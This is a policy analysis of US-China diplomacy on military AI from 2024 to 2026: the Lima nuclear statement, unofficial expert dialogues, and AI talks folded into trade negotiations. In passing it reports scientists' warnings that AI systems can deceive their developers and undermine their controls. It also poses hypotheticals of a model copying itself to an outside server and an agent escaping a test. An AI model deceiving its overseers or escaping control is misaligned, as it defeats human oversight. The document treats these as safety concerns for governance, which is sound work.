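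Lawfare suggests several reasons for the failure at Woodside. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States had already committed to keeping humans in control, so it had nothing new to offer in return. People also tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from a rival, a bias known as reactive devaluation. Sullivan later gave similar explanations. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He has also written that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would show that Beijing and Moscow differed.

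In the autumn of 2024 China still seemed unwilling to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently declined to join a statement in Seoul against the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese but said, according to the White House transcript, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

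Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "a year of grinding diplomacy". One of its two authors, Daniel Remler, took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department. Both accounts come from the American side, whose officials have some interest in making the result look hard-won, but the failures at Woodside and Seoul also suggest that the negotiations were difficult.

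### Why this and not the arms talks

Part of the answer is the distinction Sullivan drew in Lima between arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, and risk reduction, which covers the practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. In its summaries of Lima, China put the sentence on nuclear weapons next to AI and the UN resolutions on AI that the two countries had co-sponsored, so it could agree without appearing to resume the talks it had halted over Taiwan.

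That can't be the whole explanation, because notice of missile launches is also a risk-reduction measure and China had refused it. China probably treated the two differently because of what each required. Giving notice would require China to tell Washington something about its forces each time it tested a missile, for as long as the arrangement lasted. The Lima sentence did not require China to disclose anything or take any immediate action.

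China also gave up very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons, whether to people or machines. It cites the "Chairman Responsibility System", under which China's armed forces answer to Xi. An American president who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war could expect to lose office. Sullivan himself said there was no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

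The promise required little of China, but Beijing may have taken so long to make it because it worried less about the statement than about what might come after it. According to CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, China would regard any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which it distrusts, partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The wording China finally accepted was narrower than the ban on AI in command and control that newspapers had expected at Woodside. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which probably helped, since China's military remained free to use AI everywhere else in nuclear command and control.

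The two sides also had a working channel, since Sullivan and Wang kept meeting after the arms control officials had stopped. Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima, gave them a deadline. China could give a departing president a success without committing itself to further meetings with his officials.

### A promise with no meetings

When relations are bad, a declaration is harder to abandon than a series of talks. China could halt the arms talks by refusing the next round, but the Lima statement involves no further meetings. To withdraw from it, a government would have to announce that it no longer thought humans should control nuclear weapons. That would frighten its own public as well as its rival, and it would be a poor way to protest an arms sale.

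The statement may also be useful inside each government. An officer who thinks a new system leaves too little to human judgement can point out that the president has promised otherwise. This would help most in Beijing, where officers have few other grounds for objecting, though outsiders would probably not hear about it.

The statement sets up no procedure for an emergency, though. If a Chinese AI system mistook an American exercise for an attack, officers who doubted it would have to call Washington on one of the existing hotlines, despite their problems. Neither government can inspect the other's warning systems, and neither has promised to report a false alarm or fix the fault that caused it. The statement has survived every quarrel since 2024 because it has not required either government to do anything.

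Sullivan called the statement a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety. When a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the statement, he said, "No, obviously not." He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue on AI, but that it had not seemed particularly interested.

### After Biden

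Neither government appears to have disowned the statement, but both were slow to build on it. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and according to CNAS, no talks had followed by the time Trump was preparing to visit Beijing in 2026.

CNAS wanted Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and then let experts work out "what implementation looks like in concrete terms". It also wanted to extend the talks to conventional forces, where accidents seem more likely. These talks would address, for instance, what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Chatham House also thought the two leaders could make progress by telling each other how they thought AI might cause nuclear escalation.

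Xi has since repeated the general idea. At the White House in September 2026, he told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi edition (2026). His remark covers far more than nuclear weapons but is much vaguer than the Lima statement.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, its name for AI):

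- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. Taken literally, the first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile because nobody has time to approve each shot. The other two apply only to "major" actions, and Bessent did not explain which actions count as major.

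The official Chinese account contains none of them. Xinhua reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, separate from the points it lists as agreed by both sides, and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua also reports that Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The Chinese military's news site carried the same text and added nothing about the armed forces.

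Bessent may still be right. Xi's sentence is broad enough to include military decisions, and the leaders may have discussed them in more detail than Beijing published. After Lima, China's first summary also left out military AI, and its second included it. But in 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment within a day, in nearly the same words. For Shenzhen, there is only Bessent's description in a television interview, and he does not run the armed forces.

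If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen agreement is wider than the Lima statement because it covers conventional forces, which are far more likely than nuclear forces to meet in the Taiwan Strait. It may also be weaker, because the presidents spoke in Lima of human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*, a word that covers an officer who watches a screen and could in principle object. Even so, the commander with six minutes would satisfy both agreements.

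Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, because "there's nothing to do with competition" in requiring a human for a major operation. He is right that neither country has to slow its AI research to keep a person in charge of launching an attack. The meeting also went ahead despite the dispute over chips, even though the Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier.

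Military competition is a bigger problem for his claim. Both militaries want AI for its speed, and human approval slows it down. Suppose an AI system can propose a hundred targets in the time an officer needs to examine one. A commander who fears that the other side has stopped examining each target will be tempted to let the officer approve the whole list at once. A human would still be involved, so this would formally comply with the agreement. The two militaries could guard against this by agreeing on what a person must know before approving a strike and how long they must have to decide, but they do not seem to have started. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

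## Unofficial expert exchanges: what survives when governments stop talking

While US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, experts from the two countries were discussing it unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described these experts as influential and closely tied to their governments. The governments never held a second round of talks, but the experts kept meeting. By September 2026, China and the West had twelve series of unofficial dialogues on AI, according to a count by the organisation Concordia AI that Kimmel cites in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

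These exchanges have lasted much longer than the Geneva talks did. It is harder to show that they have changed what either government does.

### Brookings and Tsinghua, since 2019

The oldest of the three best-known exchanges grew out of a session on AI that Tsinghua University held at its annual peace forum in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings then proposed regular talks to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and the first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

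Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American team since about 2023. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team of mostly international relations and law scholars, along with two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay for the meetings, which take place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

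For the first few years, the participants published nothing. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thinks this reduced the pressure on them. He thinks the dinners also helped, because people who had already met in person found it easier to continue online during the pandemic.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought military AI could fail. Meserole's reason was that if a country thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to deploy unsafe systems early and will be tempted to cut corners itself. Reading the other side's memo gives each side less reason to cut corners. This can help even if the governments don't agree on anything, as long as the participants tell officials what they learned.

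The teams also worked through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country owned the system. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Serving officers would find this difficult, because their moves might reveal how their own military would react.

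The main published product is a glossary. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they reached joint interpretations of 25. For the first six terms, they compared definitions already published by their governments' agencies and did not try to merge them. Such comparisons are useful because they can prevent misunderstandings in negotiations. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. Beijing can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would exclude nearly everything a military might want to build. An American negotiator who did not know this could take that support as a concession when the two sides still disagreed.

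Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that when substantive dialogue between the two countries had become difficult, discussing terms still gave the experts common ground. Neither government had much reason to object to experts comparing definitions that were already public.

### The scientists' dialogues, since 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, most of whom worry about losing control of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI ran that meeting with a Berkeley research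 centre and Britain's Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has since organised the series with local partners. IDAIS has held five meetings, one every seven or eight months on average.

Each meeting ends with a public statement that the participants sign. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the first four:

- **Near Oxford, October 2023:** a call for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance.
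- **Beijing, March 2024:** a set of "red lines", including bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, deceive its creators or help build weapons of mass destruction.
- **Venice, September 2024:** a proposal to treat AI safety as a "global public good", with international agreements on preparing for emergencies.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** a warning that some existing systems can already deceive their developers and undermine their controls.

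The fifth, in London in April 2026, warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states previously had (Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

In Venice, the scientists asked states to carve out AI safety as an area for cooperation, in effect asking for it to be insulated from the wider rivalry. In the same statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they suggested enforcing safety standards by making market access conditional on compliance, which would link safety to trade. The two ideas are compatible in principle, but a government whose companies lost a market over a safety rule would probably treat the matter as a trade dispute.

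China-US Focus has criticised unofficial AI dialogues for relying on foreign policy and military people, with few participants from industry. This criticism applies more to the Brookings–Tsinghua teams than to IDAIS. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai.

### Company experts in Geneva, 2023

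The third exchange had the closest links to the people who build the most advanced models. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings the following January. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of that report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. The two sides discussed AI's risks and how to encourage investment in safety research. The organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

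The Shaikh Group, a mediation group that usually works in conflict regions, led the talks. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, as Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* notes. So employees of American developers were talking mainly to Chinese academics and officials' advisers, who could not change how a Chinese company trained its models. The meetings seem to have produced no joint statement, and it is unclear whether they continued.

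### Did they keep meeting?

The table sets some of these meetings beside the state of official contact.

| Date | Official contact | Unofficial meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Most high-level military contact cut off | Company experts, Geneva |
| October 2023 | Military contact still cut off | Company experts, Geneva; IDAIS, near Oxford |
| February 2024 | AI talks agreed but not yet begun | Ninth Brookings–Tsinghua round, Munich |
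| September 2024 | Nuclear talks halted; second AI round promised | IDAIS, Venice |
| April 2025 | No AI talks; tariff war escalating | Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, online |
| July 2025 | No AI talks | IDAIS, Shanghai |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | Digital economy dialogue, Beijing |
| April 2026 | No AI talks | IDAIS, London |

Brookings and Tsinghua held nine rounds of dialogue in the 52 months to February 2024. They had held five more by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is about one round every six months in both periods, so the dialogue did not slow down when the official talks lapsed. A round may have been postponed after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, which these totals would not show. But all eight countermeasures Beijing announced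 then concerned government contacts rather than scholars.

The online meeting in April 2025 took place a day after Trump announced steep new tariffs on China and most other countries. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) reports a full programme on AI. The meeting was easier to hold because nobody had to travel.

Participants at the Beijing meeting that October even discussed semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). American officials had refused to negotiate over chip controls at the Geneva talks. Former officials and academics can discuss the controls more freely because they have no power to make concessions.

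Regular meetings also give an exchange time to recover from a bad round. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, says that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others made sudden progress. The government talks in Geneva had only one meeting, so if that round was a bad one, there were no later rounds in which to make progress.

### From a meeting to a government

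Ideas from unofficial meetings can reach governments when participants brief officials or take government jobs themselves. The IDAIS scientists have also presented their statements directly to senior Chinese officials, after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm. It describes no similar visit to Washington. These presentations are good evidence that the ideas reached people in power, but neither they nor the reported enthusiasm shows that anyone acted on the ideas.

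Kahl has suggested one case where a government acted. At the 2025 webinar, he said the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in Lima two months earlier. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and attributed that progress to the glossary.

The dates and wording fit this account. Brookings published the two teams' "common understanding" on nuclear weapons in the spring of 2024, before Lima. The teams' wording, which covers only the "final decision" to use the weapons, is much closer to the presidents' sentence than the broader American rule of 2022 is.

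However, the American proposal did not start with the dialogue. The United States, Britain and France had already made the broader commitment together, and Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, told Breaking Defense before the Woodside summit of 2023 that the White House wanted to discuss the subject with Beijing. Kahl was running Pentagon policy when Washington adopted its rule, so the idea may well have passed from the government to the dialogue. Sullivan, who negotiated the sentence, calls unofficial talks valuable but credits the result to negotiations between governments. Negotiators could also have arrived at a narrower phrase on their own, because it commits both sides to less.

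The claim is more plausible if it is about Beijing. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle for years could have told officials that China would give up little by accepting it and that the Americans did not seem to be setting a trap. Somebody on the Chinese side would have to confirm this, and apparently nobody has. At most, the evidence supports the view that the dialogue may have made a government proposal easier for China to accept.

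A newer candidate is the incident channel agreed in September 2026. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Xiao Qian proposed better communication between the two governments about major AI incidents. The IDAIS scientists had asked in April for arrangements to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats across borders (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). But by then many other people were proposing something similar, and several serious incidents had given both governments their own reasons to want a channel.

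Unofficial talks can also pass on bad news, as Kulacki thinks the Chinese nuclear experts did before Beijing halted the arms talks in 2024.

### The price of deniability

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". If an official suggests a compromise, the other side may treat it as an offer, but when a professor suggests it, the government can ignore it if it goes badly. Edelman adds that outsiders can hold the hundred-hour dialogues and write the fifty-page studies that officials have no time for.

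The governments can also ignore the work when it goes well. Brookings published its list of suitable topics for the official talks only weeks before they began. By then its experts had spent more than four years learning what the Chinese side would and would not discuss. The delegations still arrived in Geneva with different ideas of what the meeting was for, a problem the unofficial dialogue should have helped to prevent. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

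Including serving officials would give the discussions more influence, but the officials would have to follow instructions, and their government could order them home after an arms sale. Once a meeting is important enough to shape policy, cancelling it becomes a useful form of protest.

In China, unofficial experts are closer to the government. Professors at state universities usually need permission to travel abroad or host foreign delegations, so Beijing can stop an exchange without announcing anything. The survival of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue therefore shows that Beijing was willing to let it continue, but is little evidence of what would happen if Beijing changed its mind. Beijing has good reasons to allow these talks. Xiao explained that scholars can prepare for discussions their government is not yet ready to hold directly.

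### Travel and suspicion

Both governments have made it harder for AI experts to meet. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might give away secrets, or that Washington might detain one as a bargaining chip.

The United States has barriers of its own. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has denied student and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that Washington associates with military modernisation. In May 2025 Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. The House committee on China has also pressed American universities to end research partnerships with Chinese institutions that have military ties. These measures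 do not forbid a three-day seminar, but they give a cautious university a reason to decline an invitation, particularly if retired military officers will attend.

The exchanges have so far continued partly by meeting outside the United States. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place there, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams chose neutral countries from the start. This avoids the need for American visas and the problem of China's advice about travel to the United States, but it would not help if Beijing stopped its experts from going abroad altogether. Xiao says new sanctions have sometimes made the meetings harder to hold, but the teams kept working.

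The restrictions that Tsinghua CISS describes in 2026 apply more to products than to people. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and considered extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. A Chinese engineer whose employer treats Claude as a security threat may find it awkward to explain a friendly meeting with someone from Anthropic. People with current technical knowledge are the most at risk of dropping out of exchanges on AI safety, which need them most.

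### What is there to agree on?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what US and Chinese governments and companies had written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, including national policies, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments may write for foreign audiences. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read the originals line by line and labelled each passage by the risk or governance approach it discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

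A comparison of American and Chinese documents found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Transparency was one of the areas with the strongest overlap. An American government framework treats information about how a system works as a foundation for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain facts about their models. Reliability is also a concern in both countries' documents.

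This is useful evidence that the two countries worry about similar things, but weaker evidence that they could cooperate. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones and did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had applied the labels. The two countries can also mean different things by the same word. Kimmel points out that when Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting China's own technology from foreigners. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in finding subjects to discuss.

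Kimmel, a former American diplomat, used some of the paper's topics in a small poll before the September 2026 summit. Seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people active in unofficial talks or AI safety rated twelve subjects for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

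The poll is weak evidence about experts in general because it covered only thirteen people, all recruited through Kimmel's contacts. The difference between the groups is still plausible, because people who attend friendly seminars may overestimate what governments will do, while former negotiators may be too discouraged by talks that failed for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Do the exchanges leak?

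Critics worry that an American who explains how to test or control an advanced model is teaching a rival something it would otherwise have to work out itself. Safety knowledge is hard to separate from other knowledge about AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, accept that this can happen and ask where the danger is greatest. They review why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies, how American and Chinese researchers cooperate on AI now, and how they manage the risks. They then identify four dangers: joint work could advance harmful capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a participant an opening to do harm. They weigh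 these dangers in four areas of technical safety research.

The risk of sharing AI safety research differs by area. Tests of whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are among the riskiest things to share. For instance, examiners grading a model's answers about making a nerve agent need to know the correct answers, and a list of those would be dangerous. Research on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with AI) and on shared safety protocols looks more suitable for cooperation. Two laboratories could agree on how quickly to report an escaped AI agent without revealing how they train their agents.

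Most of the known output of the unofficial exchanges carries little risk of this kind. The first glossary entries compare public definitions, and the IDAIS scientists publish their conclusions. A Chinese company that wanted to copy an American model would learn more by distilling it. The objection applies more strongly to the 2023 Geneva meetings, because employees of AI developers know things that their companies have not published. White House officials were briefed beforehand, but the briefing could not control what participants said over dinner.

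A country should also want its rival to have some kinds of knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations. Similarly, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers knew how to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test and into a foreign power grid. Methods that also make the agent much more capable are difficult cases, and the critics may be right about them.

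In Kimmel's poll, the subjects that scored highest for value and feasibility combined included the risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues find shared testing most dangerous in this area. Experts could still compare what kinds of misuse they have seen and which safeguards failed, but they would have to avoid sharing the test questions.

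## The 2026 AI dialogue, held inside the trade talks

When Washington and Beijing resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, they gave the job to their trade negotiators. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI in the same round of meetings as tariffs and the trade truce. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans had tried to keep AI separate from such disputes. Linking AI to trade negotiations that both governments want to complete makes the AI talks harder to neglect, but it also makes a trade war more likely to end them.

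### From Beijing to New York

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The paper notes that this focus is convenient because both governments can discuss the threat from criminals and terrorists without accusing each other of anything.

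A Treasury secretary is an odd choice to lead talks on AI risk. Fudan's analysts attribute the choice partly to personnel changes, since David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory role in March. They add that the two trade teams had been discussing AI before the summit. These officials were already meeting, so convenience may explain the trade setting as much as design does.

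Little happened in public for the next four months. In mid-September, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments had signed nothing since May. When Agence France-Presse asked on 7 September whether AI talks would take place within weeks, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject, according to Phoenix Television.

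The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent and He led the American and Chinese teams, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, was also on the American team. The official Chinese report, carried by China Daily, describes the trade discussions and then adds one sentence about AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists the rest of the agenda: tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce.

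Neither government published a separate account of the AI discussion. Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A person on the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

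### "By November" or "in November"

Xi was at the White House four days after the New York talks. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reflects the odd position of the American negotiators, who were discussing limits that their president publicly rejected.

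Both governments nevertheless announced a dialogue. The White House announced it late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, its cabinet, published its own version the next day. The comparison below relies on the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

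| | White House | State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel | a bilateral communication channel |

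The wording is so similar that the two teams probably drafted it together. By contrast, the two governments had described the Geneva meeting in largely different terms.

The two versions differ slightly on the date, since a session in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese schedule. The Chinese wording commits the governments to a particular month, which makes it easier to check whether they kept to it. Neither version names the attendees, place or agenda, or mentions any meeting after November. The governments had therefore agreed to one more exchange, which is more than they managed at Geneva, but not yet to regular meetings.

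They also disagreed about what to call the subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Beijing kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless, but it shows that one government's report of an agreement isn't enough to establish what the other accepted.

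Beijing openly treated AI as one part of the whole relationship. China's full list of eight summit outcomes, published by Xinhua, puts trade fifth and AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that talking to Washington about AI would help to build the "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" that the two leaders had endorsed, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Zhao Lijian made a similar point about climate in 2021, in less friendly terms. If AI talks help to build the relationship, Beijing can also withdraw from them when it thinks the relationship has gone wrong.

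### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, Wallstreetcn reported. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in 2024, so her answer suggests that another ministry is now in charge. The commerce ministry is the most likely candidate because it announced the New York session.

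Bessent gave the clearest description of the plan at a dinner in New York on 10 November, where he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Phoenix Television's report of the dinner (2026) describes super intelligence as a priority for American consultations with China in Shenzhen, so Washington may have meant those talks to be the exchange Bessent described.

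When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but they did not go into what it meant. Nobody seems to have explained what the guardrails are. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which may be one of them. In China's published account, Xi urged AI safety, but the agreed points do not include any guardrails.

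As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that a separate expert session took place in November or named anyone who attended. The leaders' conversation and Bessent's consultations in Shenzhen may have counted as the exchange. Officials may also have met quietly, as they have on nuclear weapons this year, or the session may have been delayed. Both governments promptly published summaries of the Geneva meeting in 2024, so their silence now makes a similar formal session less likely but doesn't rule one out.

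If Shenzhen was the exchange, it probably left most of the technical work undone. Yuyuan Tantian had listed three tasks for November:

- agreeing which risks count as serious and when a model is badly out of control;
- deciding which incidents each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not;
- placing AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

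Experts could spend days on the first task alone. If an American model copied itself to a rented server and its developer deleted the copy within an hour, one government might call that a near miss and the other a serious loss of control. The two presidents are unlikely to settle the question in talks that also cover tariffs and shipping.

The last task is politically harder because it conflicts with what Washington wants. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the State Council's announcement, Guo said China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. The two governments had the same disagreement in Geneva, and moving the talks to a trade forum has not resolved it.

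### The Geneva design in reverse

American officials designed the Geneva talks to be narrow and separate from the wider relationship. The 2026 talks differ in nearly every respect.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | a separate meeting on AI | a round of trade consultations |
| Heads of delegation | officials below cabinet rank | a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier |
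| Other planned business | none, on the American view | tariffs, the truce, trade and investment councils |
| Next meeting | no date | one exchange, due by or in November |

The rest of the trade agenda is large. The planned tariff cuts cover about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly in uncontroversial categories such as farm products and holiday decorations. The two governments are also arguing over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs. It later suspended the restrictions until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. After the September summit, the White House was still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", ABC News reported.

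The leaders have to keep revisiting the truce itself. At the Washington summit they extended it by two months, to January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, reports that they would apparently decide its fate at their December meeting in Miami. They may have agreed in principle to keep the truce without settling the terms. Until they settle them, the AI talks are running alongside a truce that expires within weeks.

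### Why put AI with trade?

Senior officials attend the trade talks. He Lifeng is a vice-premier, and Bessent speaks directly to Trump. In Geneva, by contrast, a foreign ministry director-general led the Chinese delegation and would have needed several layers of approval before promising anything. Analysts of the Geneva talks complained that no agency with technical knowledge also had enough authority to keep the channel going. The trade teams have that authority but still lack the technical knowledge.

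The trade negotiators also have to keep meeting. They had held eight rounds by September, and each extension of the truce gives them a new deadline. An AI official who wants a second meeting can use a trade round that is already scheduled. This directly addresses the problem after Geneva, when both governments agreed to meet again "at an appropriate time" but never did.

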